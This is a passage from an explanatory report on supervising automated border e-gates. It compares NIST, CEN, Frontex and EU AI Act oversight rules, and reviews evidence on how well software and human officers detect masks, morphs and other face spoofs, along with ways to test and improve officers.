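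European standards writers expect less of the officer. The European Committee for Standardization's technical specification on spoofing at automated borders, *Personal identification* (CEN/TS 17262, 2018), describes gates as potentially vulnerable to spoofs "even though supervised". According to the specification, nobody directly supervises the moment when a traveller faces the camera, because the operator is typically monitoring several gates. The operator steps in mainly when the system reports a suspected fraud, a watchlist hit or repeated failures to match.

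According to CEN, a nearby operator has some deterrent effect, but only against conspicuous objects and unusually slow or repeated attempts, which other travellers might also notice. Inspectors saw something similar at British airports.

The specification therefore concentrates on PAD and how to evaluate it. One of its measures is the match rate of the most successful type of spoof in the lowest of five difficulty classes. If 1% of attempts with one type and 20% with another produced a match, the result would be 20%, not the average. This prevents a laboratory from obscuring a weakness against one type by averaging in good results against easier ones. But a hyper-realistic mask might belong in a higher class, and this measure would then exclude it. CEN confirmed the specification in 2022, though countries may keep national standards that conflict with it.

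CEN's *Personal identification* (CEN/TS 18139, 2025) covers capturing faces and fingerprints to compare with identity documents, including protection against morphs and spoofs. It warns that reducing human interaction creates new security threats, and calls a complete security assessment "essential". An agency that replaces a passport desk with a gate should therefore reassess the risks, even if it keeps an officer nearby. Neither specification covers the photos people supply for a passport, through which morphs enter the system.

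Frontex recommends PAD, which places it between the American and European approaches. Under Frontex's definition, an agency may have valid reasons to ignore a recommendation after weighing the consequences. It is also unclear from the wording whether a gate that only gives the operator live video would satisfy the recommendation. Frontex's list of typical operator tasks includes watching travellers for suspicious behaviour but does not specifically mention comparing faces or looking for masks.

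### Who has to pass a test

NIST asks more of staff than the European standards do. Anyone who compares faces must be trained and assessed, then reassessed every year and retrained if necessary. The training must cover relatives, twins and other lookalikes. The same rules apply to staff who review a face after the software has failed to match it, such as referrals officers. British monitoring officers, by comparison, got about an hour of informal training.

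But the software, unlike the staff, has to meet a numerical standard. An algorithm for one-to-one comparison may wrongly match at most one pair in 10,000 and wrongly reject at most one in 100. Independent laboratories must periodically test both the matching and the PAD software, and the organisation must publish at least a summary of the results. The organisation sets its own test for staff, with no minimum score, and shows the procedures to client organisations if they ask.

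The Sydney passport officers accepted 14% of impostors, 1,400 times the wrong-match rate that NIST allows for software. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the experimenters chose similar-looking people, while laboratories testing software often pair strangers at random. It still seems odd to limit the software's error rate strictly without setting any limit for the person who reviews its decisions.

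NIST's assessment of staff covers comparing faces, not spotting masks. Staff must learn to recognise signs of fraud, but there is no test for the rule about non-natural materials. NIST recommends independent testing of anti-fraud measures, for example by people who pose as attackers, and these tests could include the operators. If an operator caught every spoof in 42 trials, that would be enough to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 7% of a given set of spoofs. The spoofs would need to appear unexpectedly among honest applicants, because otherwise the test would only measure how well the operator performs when expecting a fake.

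NIST also requires controls against staff who collude with an applicant, since an employee who can overrule the software can do so dishonestly.

Frontex recommends that an independent laboratory or official agency measure the face algorithm's performance, and that border agencies monitor the algorithm's error rates at least periodically. Its technical guidelines don't recommend similar checks on the operator's performance. The closest equivalent is the white-hat testing in its companion operational guidelines, in which people try to get through a working gate and so test the officer as well as the machine.

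Even the machine is hard to test, according to CEN. Many gates keep trying new frames until one matches, so the frame saved from an honest traveller is the one that matched their own passport. Comparing that frame with other people's passports gives each passport only one chance to match, whereas a real impostor would get several. Frontex's method of using the last ten passports has this weakness and probably underestimates the rate of false accepts. A direct test would need several thousand people to use someone else's passport, which CEN considers unfeasible. Testing the whole checkpoint is difficult for the same reason, but an agency would need far fewer trials to find out whether officers miss half of all spoofs or a tenth.

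### Which gates the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which probably do not include ordinary e-gates.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on biometrics includes remote identification but excludes verification that only confirms people are who they claim to be. The entry on borders includes systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons", except for verifying travel documents. Recital 60 repeats that exception. A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog concludes that the Act treats biometric verification as limited risk, and objects that verification can lead to discrimination too.

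A lawyer could argue that the border entry covers an e-gate's face comparison. "Verification of travel documents" might mean only checking that a passport is genuine, not that it belongs to the person holding it, and "biometric recognition" includes one-to-one verification in the international vocabulary that CEN uses. The exclusion in the biometrics entry makes this reading less likely, since it suggests that legislators didn't regard one-to-one checks as especially dangerous. A gate that searches a watchlist by face, or finds a traveller in a database without using a passport, is identifying people and is much more likely to count as high-risk. British gates are outside EU law.

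The oversight rules don't yet apply to any gate. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include biometrics and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but separate arrangements apply to those meant for public authorities.

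The same regulation weakened a duty that applies at every level of risk. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding. If an ordinary e-gate isn't high-risk, this may be the Act's only requirement about what a monitoring officer knows. Organisations that use high-risk systems must still ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

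### Awareness and a second pair of eyes

The current oversight rule, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

But an overseer can be aware of this bias and still have it, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented it. A manufacturer might meet this part of Article 14 by putting a warning in the manual, which would probably do little at a gate. The power to overrule the machine is more useful, if the officer has it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, argues that an overseer lacks real authority if a manager reviews each override as an exception.

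For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for border control, migration, asylum and law enforcement.

Suppose that each checker confirms 90% of the system's correct identifications and 30% of its wrong ones, and that they work independently. Both will confirm 81% of the correct identifications and 9% of the wrong ones. Requiring both to confirm would protect many innocent people from a wrong accusation, but it would also reject more correct identifications than a single checker would. These figures are invented, and independence is hard to achieve because both checkers know what the system decided. If the second checker also knows the first one's answer, the benefit shrinks further, because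 a colleague's opinion can be as persuasive as a computer's.

The rule wouldn't help against an impostor at an ordinary e-gate, because when the machine wrongly accepts a face, the gate opens without anyone confirming the match.

### A capable overseer, assumed or proved

| Text | Nearby person as a defence against spoofs | PAD | Test of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes, on site | Required for remote checks | Yearly, on comparing faces, with no pass mark |
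| CEN, 2018 | Only against conspicuous attempts | Central to the specification | No clause devoted to it |
| CEN, 2025 | Warns of new threats when human interaction falls | Included in its guidance | No clause devoted to it |
| Frontex technical guidelines | Live video is optional | Recommended | None specified |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Does not mention spoofs | Does not mention it | None specified |

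None of these texts requires an agency to show that its supervisors catch a given share of spoofs. Critics of human oversight rules see this as a general weakness. Governance specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warn that oversight isn't a complete safeguard and depends on the overseer's knowledge, training and authority. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works.

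The two ends of that range could give opposite results at the same airport. A checklist might confirm that the officer has a screen, a training record and a button to stop the gate, while an experiment might find that the same officer misses most masks. Checklists are cheap, and their results are easy to compare between airports. They would expose some failings, such as a monitoring desk without a radio, but they can't show whether an officer notices an impostor.

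Catching spoofs is only one reason to have a person supervise face verification, and perhaps not the main one. Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Recital 73, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the two-person check by the serious consequences of a wrong match for the people concerned. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* points out that people at borders are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions. NIST forbids organisations from rejecting an applicant over a supposed duplicate found in a database search until a person has reviewed the result, and it requires a way to complain. CEN's 2025 specification recommends an alternative procedure, which may involve a human operator, for people whom an automatic system wrongly rejects.

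These duties arise far more often than spoofs. If a gate wrongly rejects 5% of rightful holders (Frontex's limit) and one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, it rejects about 500 rightful holders for every impostor who arrives. Each rejected holder needs someone who can listen, look at the passport and correct the mistake, and an officer can do this well without noticing a mask.

However, fairness depends partly on the officer's skill. An officer who hears an appeal may have to compare the same two faces that the machine compared, and could wrongly refuse the rightful holder, as some of the Sydney officers did. The courtyard experiment also suggests that officers might be quicker to suspect honest travellers of wearing a mask when the travellers are from a different ethnic group. Agencies should therefore test officers for wrongful suspicion as well as for missed impostors.

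Accountability requires less skill at judging faces, but the person accountable needs the power and information to answer for a decision. A monitoring officer who sees only a gate's match result can't explain it, and the Home Office has promised not to blame officers for the gates' errors. The managers who chose the system, set its threshold and decided how many gates one person would watch are then responsible for those errors.

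## Machine spoof detection and ways to improve supervision

An officer has to catch the spoofs that get past the gate's presentation attack detection (PAD). In laboratory tests, the best PAD software now detects masks more reliably than people do. But many products miss too many spoofs or stop too many honest users, and even a very good one leaves some work for the officer.

### What PAD examines

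PAD looks for differences between a live face and a copy of one. Jia, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Spoofing and Anti-Spoofing with Wax Figure Faces*, describe several kinds of evidence it can use:

- Texture: paper, screens and silicone have a different fine pattern from skin.
- Depth and shape: a print or a screen is flat. This helps less with a mask, which has a nose and cheeks of its own.
- Infrared light: skin and mask materials reflect different amounts of light at wavelengths people can't see.
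- Movement and other signs of life: a system can track blinking and gaze, or measure heat and pulse.

Developers of deep-learning systems train the software on many pictures of real and fake faces. The software learns patterns that separate the two, so developers don't have to choose the evidence in advance. Passive systems check a picture or video without requiring the user to do anything, while active ones prompt the user to blink or turn their head.

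PAD makes two kinds of error, each with its own rate:

- miss rate = spoofs accepted as genuine ÷ spoofs presented
- false alarm rate = genuine users rejected as spoofs ÷ genuine users

Engineers call the miss rate APCER and the false alarm rate BPCER. As with face matching, moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. The international testing standard requires a separate miss rate for each type of spoof, according to *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020). A single average could hide a weakness against one type.

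### Government tests

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers for NIST. The algorithms judged stored images, about 21,000 of real faces and 20,000 of spoofs. The table shows how many spoofs each missed in still pictures at a false alarm rate of 1%. NIST considers limiting false alarms suitable for e-gates, where nearly everyone is honest.

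| Type of spoof | Pictures | Missed by the best algorithm | Missed by the tenth best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Print or screen, with its edges and the user's hands usually in view | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Print or screen, close-up | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |

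The best algorithm on masks did better than the super-recognisers in the 2024 mask study, who missed 11% of masks after a briefing and flagged 5% of real faces. The pictures were different, though, and with only 207 of them, an algorithm that missed none could still have a true miss rate above 1%. The best algorithm also did much better than the rest on several types of spoof.

NIST named only the spoofs that several developers could detect. An officer would be most useful against the unnamed ones, but outsiders don't know what those look like, so they can't judge whether an officer would notice them. Algorithms did worse on close-up prints and screens, where the picture left out the edges and the hands, but an officer with a direct view of the gate could still see someone holding up a photo.

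The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested commercial products with volunteers. An earlier round tested six active and 15 passive systems with 660 people, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The latest round, whose results came out in March 2026, assessed 18 systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems met the department's limit on missed attacks, compared with three of the six active ones. The successful passive system missed 1.7% of attacks, had a false alarm rate below 0.5% and took 2.3 seconds. One of the active systems missed 3.3%, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds, longer than a typical e-gate crossing.

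Those figures don't separate masks from prints and screens. Paravision (2026), which made the successful passive system, describes three classes of attack: prints and screens (A), masks and cutouts (B), and fakes that take much more effort (C). Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports another company's claim that its active system stopped every attack in classes A and B, and its passive system stopped every attack in class C. Since that company, Aware, did not meet the overall limit with its passive system, the system must have missed too many of the simpler fakes. Companies choose which results to publicise, but this result suggests that the spoofs hardest for people to notice are not always the hardest for software.

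In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested only for false alarms. They photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users, and the researchers accepted up to 3% on the worst phone. Seven systems stayed within that limit in office lighting with staff guiding the volunteers, four when an app took the pictures automatically, and one in near darkness. One system that made no false alarms in office lighting rejected 66% of people in near darkness on one phone.

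From these results, Howard and colleagues estimate that a typical system with a false alarm rate of 1.4% in office light would reject 2.8% of people with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. At ten busy e-gates handling 2,400 travellers an hour, those rates would produce about 34, 67 and 130 false alarms an hour. The two lower figures are probably more relevant, because a border agency can light its gates properly. But an agency facing 67 false alarms an hour would be tempted to relax the threshold, and the system would then let more spoofs through to the officer without flagging them.

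### People and machines on the same pictures

Jia and colleagues compared how well people and software could tell celebrities from their wax figures in internet photos. Some photos showed a celebrity standing beside the figure at its unveiling. Twenty volunteers judged whether each face was real. They missed 27% of the wax figures and called 15% of the real faces fake. The researchers' own method missed 8% of the wax figures and called about 16% of the real faces fake.

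Volunteers did better overall than all eight older algorithms in the comparison, most of which had worked well on simpler spoofs. The method that beat the volunteers had learned from other photos in the same collection, whereas the volunteers had no training. People tended to accept wax faces as real more often than the software did, while the software tended to reject real faces more often, so a person and a machine might correct some of each other's errors.

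ID R&D's *Human or Machine* (2021) compared people with a PAD product on a much larger scale. The company sells the product it tested, and its staff made the spoofs. The product judged about 175,000 pictures, including 33,000 real faces. After a short training exercise, 8,821 online workers each judged some of a random sample of 10,455 pictures. An average of 17 people saw each picture, so the company could also calculate the majority verdict.

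| Type of picture | Wrong, one person | Wrong, majority of 17 | Wrong, the company's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Screen | 15% | 9% | 0% |
| Three-dimensional mask | 2.4% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Real face | 18% | 3.5% | 1% |

People were surprisingly bad at spotting prints, but they saw only the camera's picture, in which a good print looks much like a real person. An officer in the hall would see someone holding a piece of paper. The result therefore applies better to an officer who monitors only a screen than to a roving officer. The low figure for masks doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because the category included all human-like masks and the company doesn't say how many were realistic.

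Independent tests partly support the product's perfect score. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that the company's passive system detected every spoof in the earlier Homeland Security round. In NIST's 2023 test, the company's two algorithms missed no ordinary prints or screens and 2% to 3% of silicone masks. But they missed 10% to 47% of the three undisclosed types in the table, so a perfect score on a company's own collection is weak evidence that its product detects other spoofs.

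Software also has an advantage over people in detecting blended passport photos, or morphs. Kramer and colleagues found that a simple computer model detected their carefully made morphs better than people did. In Godage and colleagues' study, the best algorithms generally outperformed the border guards and document examiners.

### Asking a person only when the machine is unsure

If the software is better on average, an agency might do best to consult people only about doubtful cases. Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection*, using digitally altered photos rather than masks or prints. Their 787 participants, few of whom compared faces professionally, had 15 seconds to study each pair of photos, one trusted and one suspect. They then said whether the suspect photo was genuine and how sure they were. Some of the suspect photos were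 morphs, face swaps or retouched images.

Participants never saw the algorithm's answer. The researchers combined human and algorithm judgments afterwards, averaging the person's confidence with the algorithm's score either for every photo or only when the score fell in an uncertain range. They set that range so that people would judge about a fifth of the photos. The table gives results for the first of two tests, in which half the suspect photos were fake. The middle two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

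| Who decided | Fakes caught | Genuine photos rejected | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 43% | 66% |
| Algorithm | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Average of both, every photo | 76% | 40% | 68% |
| Average of both, doubtful photos only | 83% | 25% | 79% |

Consulting people about every photo made the system less accurate than the algorithm alone, but consulting them only about doubtful photos made it more accurate. In the second test, where a quarter of the photos were fake, this selective approach raised accuracy from 75% to 80%. A machine-learning method that weighed the person's answer and the algorithm's together reached 85% in the same test, but it required a person to judge every photo.

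The improvement came entirely from people accepting genuine photos that the algorithm had rejected. Ibsen and colleagues counted a photo as doubtful only if the algorithm had narrowly judged it to be fake, so people could reverse that judgment but could not catch a fake the algorithm had accepted. People also cleared some fakes, so the share of fakes caught fell from 90% to 83% in the first test and from 73% to 71% in the second. This is good evidence for using officers to protect honest travellers from false alarms, but it doesn't show that officers would catch the spoofs a machine misses.

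### Choosing and training officers

Ibsen and colleagues also tried selecting the best judges, taking the top 5% of participants on one test and measuring their accuracy on the other. Accuracy was 70% instead of 66% in one direction and 74% instead of 66% in the other. Selecting people by their self-rated face recognition ability raised accuracy by only two to four percentage points. Even the best 5% were slightly less accurate than the algorithm.

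The gains were modest because participants' scores on the two tests were only moderately correlated (0.33). Some people who did very well on one test were lucky, so an agency should test candidates more than once before giving them a special role.

The evidence on selecting people to spot masks is mixed. *Individual differences in face perception and person recognition* notes that skill at spotting masks was unrelated to other face-matching abilities in Sanders and Jenkins' experiments. But those involved only 60 people, and in the much larger 2024 study super-recognisers clearly did better than students. An agency could instead test candidates directly with masks. Either way, it would probably have too few exceptional people to cover every shift, and they might be more useful at a desk where they can study a face.

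Training can appear to work very well. In *Detecting morphed passport photos*, Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018) showed 80 members of the public sets of ten faces, half of them morphs. Everyone then read tips on spotting morphs, and half also practised on 20 pairs with feedback before a final test.

| Preparation | Morphs caught before | Morphs caught after | Real faces flagged before | Real faces flagged after |
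|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips only | 50% | 71% | 23% | 7% |
| Tips and practice | 45% | 79% | 27% | 7% |

Both groups caught more morphs and wrongly flagged fewer real faces, so they had not simply become more suspicious. The tips account for most of the improvement. But before the training, participants had to look for any digital manipulation and did not know that the fakes were blends of two faces, so part of the improvement may have come from understanding the task.

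The tips also described flaws in these particular morphs, and the benefit disappeared with Kramer and colleagues' more carefully made morphs. Both studies tested people immediately, so they don't show how much anyone would remember months later, after seeing thousands of genuine photos.

A briefing on masks has better support. In the 2024 study, students' detection rate rose by 33 points after they received one. It needs only a short text and some example pictures, so an agency could give it to everyone. The agency would have to choose realistic examples and update them as masks improve.

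### Keeping judgements independent

If knowing the machine's verdict changes how officers see a face, an agency could ask them to record their own answer first. Two of the experiments on algorithms used this order. In one, by Hua and colleagues, people often abandoned a correct first answer after seeing a wrong verdict.

The recorded answer is more useful if the agency acts on it before the officer can change it. If every disagreement had been sent for a closer look, those participants would have flagged about 45% of the wrong verdicts. They would also have flagged about a third of the right ones, too many for any busy border to recheck. The pairs were unusually difficult, so that share might be lower with ordinary travellers. The effect of answering before seeing the verdict is unknown, because neither experiment had a group that saw the verdict first. Neither experiment involved spoofs.

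Averaging independent judgements can greatly improve accuracy. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) had people and algorithms separately rate the same 20 pairs of ordinary faces. On a scale where guessing gives 50%, the typical forensic examiner scored 93% and the best algorithm 96%. When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's, the typical score was 100%, higher than for two examiners combined. The test used only 20 pairs, so a perfect score doesn't mean the combination never fails.

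In that study, the person and the machine were about equally good. In Ibsen and colleagues' experiment, people were much worse than the algorithm, and simply averaging their judgments with the algorithm's was less accurate than using the algorithm alone. So an agency needs to know how good its officers are before deciding how much weight to give their judgments.

Averaging also fails when everyone makes the same mistakes. In ID R&D's experiment, each person missed 30% of the printed photos. If their errors had been independent, a majority of 17 people would have missed only about 4%:

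P(majority wrong) = P(at least 9 of 17 people are wrong) ≈ 0.04

The observers' majority vote missed 27% of the prints. Some prints fooled nearly everyone, so extra observers looking at the same pictures would have added almost nothing. Majority voting almost eliminated errors on masks and cut false alarms on real faces from 18% to 3.5%. A second officer might therefore be more useful for clearing an honest traveller than for catching a good print on a screen. Someone with a direct view of the gate would add more than another person at the monitor, because they would have different evidence.

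The second opinion can come from another algorithm instead of a person. When Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate PAD algorithms, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation spoof. A second algorithm isn't affected by boredom and can check every traveller, though it might miss the same spoofs as the first.

### Planted tests and shorter watches

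Airports already use a system called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and then tells the baggage screener whether they caught it. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tested a related idea on volunteers who searched simulated X-rays. Short bursts of searching with feedback, in which weapons were common, helped the volunteers stay suitably willing to report a weapon when weapons became rare again. They did not become better at telling weapons from harmless objects, so an agency should expect more false alarms along with more detections.

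The simplest way to test officers at an e-gate would be to show a stranger's photo beside the traveller's live picture on the monitoring screen. An officer who said nothing either hadn't looked or hadn't noticed the difference. The agency would need to tell the officer quickly that it had planted the photo, so that no honest traveller was questioned about it. To test whether officers notice masks, the agency would have to send someone through in one.

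An officer who watches the screen for 1,000 hours a year would see about 250 planted tests if there were one every four hours. In the earlier example, the same officer would meet only 50 real impostors, or five if the gate stopped nine out of ten. With planted tests, officers would have a reason to keep looking and would learn about their misses, which they almost never do now. In the 1993 flight simulation, people supervised the computer better when its reliability varied, but not when it failed more often, so a steady supply of tests might not be enough, and the tests should probably be irregular.

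Even if the tests didn't improve officers' performance, they would be worth running because they would measure it. If officers caught 50 of 100 planted impostors, the agency would know that their true detection rate was probably between 40% and 60%. This estimate is rough, but far better than anything the British inspectors could find.

Shorter watches may help less than Mackworth's clock test suggests. In that test, people missed about 15% of the signals in the first half-hour and more than 25% afterwards. If the same pattern held for faces, changing officers every 30 minutes would keep the miss rate from rising by about ten percentage points. But the clock test used easy signals, and rest did not stop accuracy from falling in the 2015 face-matching study.

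Shorter watches are still sensible because they relieve eye strain and boredom. However, an agency could not tell whether they had helped without using planted tests. None of these experiments tested people on masks or other face spoofs.

### Sending alarms to an officer

A more promising arrangement is to have PAD check everyone and an officer examine the people it flags. The officer would see far fewer travellers, at close range and with time to look. The closest evidence on masks comes from Robertson and colleagues, who found a 90% detection rate when they asked museum visitors directly, but nobody knows how often those visitors would have mistaken a real face for a mask.

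If one in 10,000 of the 500,000 travellers a year in the earlier example presents a spoof, there will be 50 spoofs a year. PAD that catches 90% of spoofs, with a 1% false alarm rate, will flag 45 people with spoofs and about 5,000 honest travellers, or about five people for each of the 1,000 hours. An officer who recognised 90% of the flagged spoofs would catch about 40 of the 50. If the officer also wrongly suspected 8.6% of the flagged honest travellers, the rate for a bare face in the courtyard experiment, about 430 a year would face further questions. Apart from the courtyard figure and the museum's 90%, these numbers are invented.

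Only about one alarm in 112 would be real, so officers might get into the habit of dismissing them. Planted tests would help here too. An officer at the desk might also respond to an alarm by just comparing the traveller with the passport photo again. A traveller in a good mask looks like the photo, so both the officer and the desk's face-matching device would probably find a match. The alarm must therefore tell the officer to check whether the face is real.

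PAD would still miss five of the 50 spoofs in this example, and the arrangement would not help detect undisguised impostors or morphs. But the officer would be looking carefully at one face with a specific question in mind, which is the kind of task people did best in the experiments.

### Questions and behaviour

Officers can also learn things that no camera records by asking where a traveller is going, following up a strange answer and listening to the voice. Security staff in Delhi did this when they caught a young man with an elderly man's passport. Talking to a traveller might also expose a mask, because speaking moves the face, but none of the mask experiments tested this.

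Little evidence supports the idea that officers can detect deception just by watching people. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined more than 200 studies and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the studies took place in laboratories with little at stake, so an officer might do better with a frightened impostor, although many honest travellers are also nervous at a border.

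Much stronger evidence supports careful questioning. Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, ran a trial at international airports in which mock passengers with false cover stories joined the real ones. Security agents who looked for suspicious behaviour detected less than 5% of them. Agents trained to ask unexpected questions and check whether the answers were consistent detected 66%. The researchers had developed the method themselves, and the mock passengers were lying about themselves rather than wearing masks. But an impostor with a borrowed passport also has to defend a false story, so the method could well work at a border.

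Questioning 2,400 travellers an hour for even one minute each would take 40 officers, so an agency would have to reserve questioning for people whom the machine or a roving officer had already picked out.
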